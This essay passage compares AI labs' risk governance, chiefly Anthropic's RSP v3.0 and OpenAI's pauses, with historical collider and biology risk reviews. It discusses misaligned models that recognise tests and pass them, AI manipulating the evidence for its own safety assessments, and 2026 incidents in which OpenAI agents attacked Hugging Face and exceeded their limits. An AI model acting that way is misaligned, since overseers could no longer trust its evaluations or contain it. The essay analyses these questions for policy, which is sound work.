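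OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models regulated under Californian and European rules. It applies to released models, but to internal models only in some cases.

Any physicist could check Giddings and Mangano's calculation line by line, but outsiders can't see everything in Anthropic's reports, because the company may remove trade secrets and dangerous details from the public versions. Some of these omissions are sensible, but they make it more important that someone independent reads the full version.

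### Fixing the acceptable risk

Kent wanted officials to agree on a limit for the chance of catastrophe before anyone applied to run an experiment. Anthropic's policy sets no numerical limit. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models at an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. Anthropic must now explain in each risk report whether the benefits justify the risks.

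The new policy also lets Anthropic argue that its models add little to the danger that other companies' models already create. Suppose five companies each add a 1% chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 5%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would only reduce the total to about 4%. If all five rely on this argument, the total stays at 5%. Kent rejected a similar argument that compared the collider's risk with the risk from asteroids. The argument is weaker for AI because the background danger comes from companies that could also stop. As safeguards, Anthropic requires itself to report the absolute risk as well, and to get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, for any decision that depends heavily on the comparison.

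A limit as strict as Kent's would be hard to defend for AI because it does not account for benefits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects AI to bring enormous gains in medicine and poverty reduction. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he also objects to the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that developers can change the odds by training models carefully and holding them back when something looks wrong.

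He is right that this makes AI different from strangelets, whose danger depended on the laws of nature. But careful developers still need to know how much remaining risk is too much. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally decide this, and both work for a company that profits from going ahead. The residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a better claim to decide how much risk their neighbours should bear.

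### Reviewers without a stake

On paper, Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers are stricter than any that Brookhaven or CERN used. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or a close personal relationship with anyone there, and their organisation should not depend entirely on work for AI companies. They see an almost complete version of the risk report and publish their own assessment, including any criticism of Anthropic's conduct.

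But the policy requires such a review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also ask for one. Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the Trust's approval, and sends them the report at about the time it goes to the board, after the chief executive has approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Their comments can embarrass the company but can't stop it. The August report also includes a review by Claude, which may catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

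Amodei has gone further by promising to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access like an employee's. He says they have started work, and that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 recommends similar steps across the industry. Evaluators with this access could see dangerous internal use as it happens. They may also come to think like their colleagues, which was Johnson's worry about the physicists at CERN. To prevent this, companies could rotate evaluators and let them report directly to a public authority.

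A company can also withdraw a voluntary invitation. Amodei therefore wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that OpenAI also wants mandatory national safety requirements, based on what models can do, and will support state laws until Congress acts.

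### Independent lines of argument

Giddings and Mangano arranged their arguments so that each would hold if the previous one failed. Anthropic tries something similar for its claim that severe, hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. It gives four reasons, and rates the conclusion that each supports on its own:

- experience with earlier Claude models ("unlikely");
- experience with deliberately adversarial training ("somewhat unlikely");
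- the way the company trained these particular models ("somewhat unlikely");
- tests of how the models behave ("unlikely").

Four moderately strong arguments can together support a strong conclusion if each would fail for a different reason. But a model that can tell when it is being tested could undermine several of them at once, and Anthropic acknowledges this limitation.

Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the other evidence leaves a 10% chance that a model is misaligned. A sound model always passes the tests, and a misaligned one passes one time in ten. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

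(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 1.1%.

If misaligned models usually recognise the tests and pass nine times in ten, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 9%, so it is almost no evidence of safety. Physicists never had this problem, because gold nuclei behave the same whether or not anyone is testing them.

Experience with earlier models can mislead too. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) describe how Boeing defended a new subsystem on its 737 MAX-8 airliner by pointing to its success on a military tanker aircraft. The airliner's version worked differently in important ways, and fatal crashes followed. Anthropic acknowledges that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, in which case the good behaviour of earlier models would be a poor guide to the behaviour of later ones.

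The deeper difficulty is that AI has no settled theory like the one the bomb physicists used to calculate a worst case. Nobody knows how to calculate the worst goal that training could produce. AI systems may also start doing much of the research behind their own safety assessments, and Anthropic warns that analysts would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated the evidence.

### Naming the finding that would stop the work

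Anthropic's original policy came close to this practice. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company pledged to stop training any model that reached a given threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen.

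Critics see the new version of Anthropic's policy as a broken promise. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the new version a plan of action and says its central principle is trust. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it is better to withdraw a promise openly than to break it quietly in a crisis. But outsiders shouldn't rely much on a company's promise to stop if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep.

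The company will still delay development in two situations. Both concern models "highly capable" enough to cross its threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong argument for safety. This promise lapses if it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

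Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

The threshold has been hard to define. One way to cross it is for AI systems doing AI research to help double the overall rate of progress. If computing power and better methods together normally make AI development nine times more effective in a year, doubling the rate would make that year's gain 81-fold. In a February entry on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling out that an earlier version of the threshold had been crossed required more subjective judgements than it would like. It revised the definition in April and again in July 2026.

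On 10 November, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold. The filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), bases this claim on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, concludes with some uncertainty that this model has not met the threshold. Both statements can be true, but the difference matters because Anthropic's promises to delay depend on whether it has, or soon will have, a model that crosses the threshold.

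UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic has sometimes been slow to notice that its progress had accelerated, and may be slow again. A rule against making a mirror bacterium is easier to apply than a threshold for AI self-improvement, because biologists would know whether they were about to make one.

Companies can set measurable tests in advance when the subject allows it. In February, Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October, after comparing its automated system with several months of outsiders' results. Anthropic judged its own success, but by a standard it had set beforehand. A company could similarly specify in advance which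 test result would stop a training run.

### The incidents of 2026

Unlike collider physicists, AI developers have near misses to learn from. OpenAI tightened the isolation, network access and permissions of its research systems after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Also in July, OpenAI described a separate problem with a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff saw failures the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to design new tests and better monitoring, and then restored limited access.

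These events show that AI systems have exceeded their limits in practice, not only in thought experiments. They also show that a developer's tests and barriers can fail, much as mislabelled samples showed that a secure flu laboratory could send out live virus. Developers can use such failures to improve their safeguards.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents did not permanently escape human control, and neither incident required them to be able to defeat a determined human response. The recovery also does not prove that people would regain control of a more capable system. Even if developers had contained all of 20 similar incidents, the chance of failing to contain the next one could still be as high as 15% (the approximate 95% upper bound by the rule of three), assuming the next system is no more capable than the earlier ones.

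### Do developers stop?

After the July attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold while it checked its safeguards with smaller ones. OpenAI was also responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. In August it said that many other tasks involving Astra would stay paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, and that safety research would move first. According to the company's September post *Path to Astra*, the largest run restarted on 28 August.

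These pauses are better evidence than Compton's later remark about the atomic test, because OpenAI gave up time in a competitive market. A threshold written down beforehand also seems to have influenced the decision. Starting with smaller runs resembles the cautious preliminary experiments that Kent recommended for colliders.

But the attack had already happened, and the training pause lasted only two weeks, compared with seven months for the Asilomar pause. OpenAI also decided for itself when the danger had fallen enough to resume training. We still don't know whether an AI company would stop for a year while its rivals continued.

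Commercial pressure makes this less likely. Anthropic declared that its threshold had been met nine days before its shares were due to start trading, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Its founders accepted in a letter to investors that safe development might require slower progress, but shareholders may be less patient once a slowdown costs them money.

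### Is the comparison a mistake?

Many critics reject comparisons between AI and nuclear technology. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The main objections she found are that AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect, and experts disagree about the danger. These are good reasons not to copy a nuclear treaty, but Hatz replies that failures and differences can also be instructive. According to one of the works she reviews, the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Chinese officials could object for the same reason to Amodei's proposal to cooperate with China on AI safety while keeping restrictions on the export of advanced chips.

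The five practices depend less than a treaty does on AI being technically similar to the earlier technologies. For example, a reviewer with a financial interest is a problem whether the review is about gold nuclei or software.

Kroll and colleagues think AI developers should learn from ordinary safety engineering and stop treating AI as an alien technology. They argue that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed, because the danger comes from how people, machines and incentives interact. A model's test scores therefore can't establish that the system around it is safe. They reject speculation about existential risk from future inventions as a distraction. Their account fits the 2026 incidents well, since isolation, permissions and monitoring are all parts of the wider system. It is less convincing about a first catastrophe, because many of their lessons come from investigations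 of disasters such as Chernobyl and *Challenger*, and no such investigation could follow human extinction.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers a reasonable compromise. He would govern most uses of AI with standards, audits and liability, and reserve stricter measures, including capability thresholds, staged release and international coordination, for extreme uses. One of his warning signs is evidence that AI systems are materially improving their own training without human oversight. Anthropic's November announcement falls short of that but is a reason to prepare the stricter measures now.

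Others want development to stop until someone has shown that it is safe, a burden of proof that biologists accepted for mirror bacteria. They argue that developers cannot yet rule out an irreversible catastrophe. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause, condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that can improve itself.

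Amodei calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His point about rival states is a strong argument against one country stopping alone, but it does not rule out a joint halt that each side could verify. The benefits count more against a long halt than a short one. Most would still be available after a year's delay, although some patients would die waiting. His claim that safe development is possible assumes the point in dispute.

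It is harder to say what would end a halt. Physicists could settle the fear about black holes with a calculation and observations of dense stars, but there is no comparable way to show that an AI system is safe if it might recognise when it is being tested. Unless supporters of a halt name the evidence they would accept, a temporary halt could become a permanent ban, which would need a much stronger justification because people would lose the benefits of AI.
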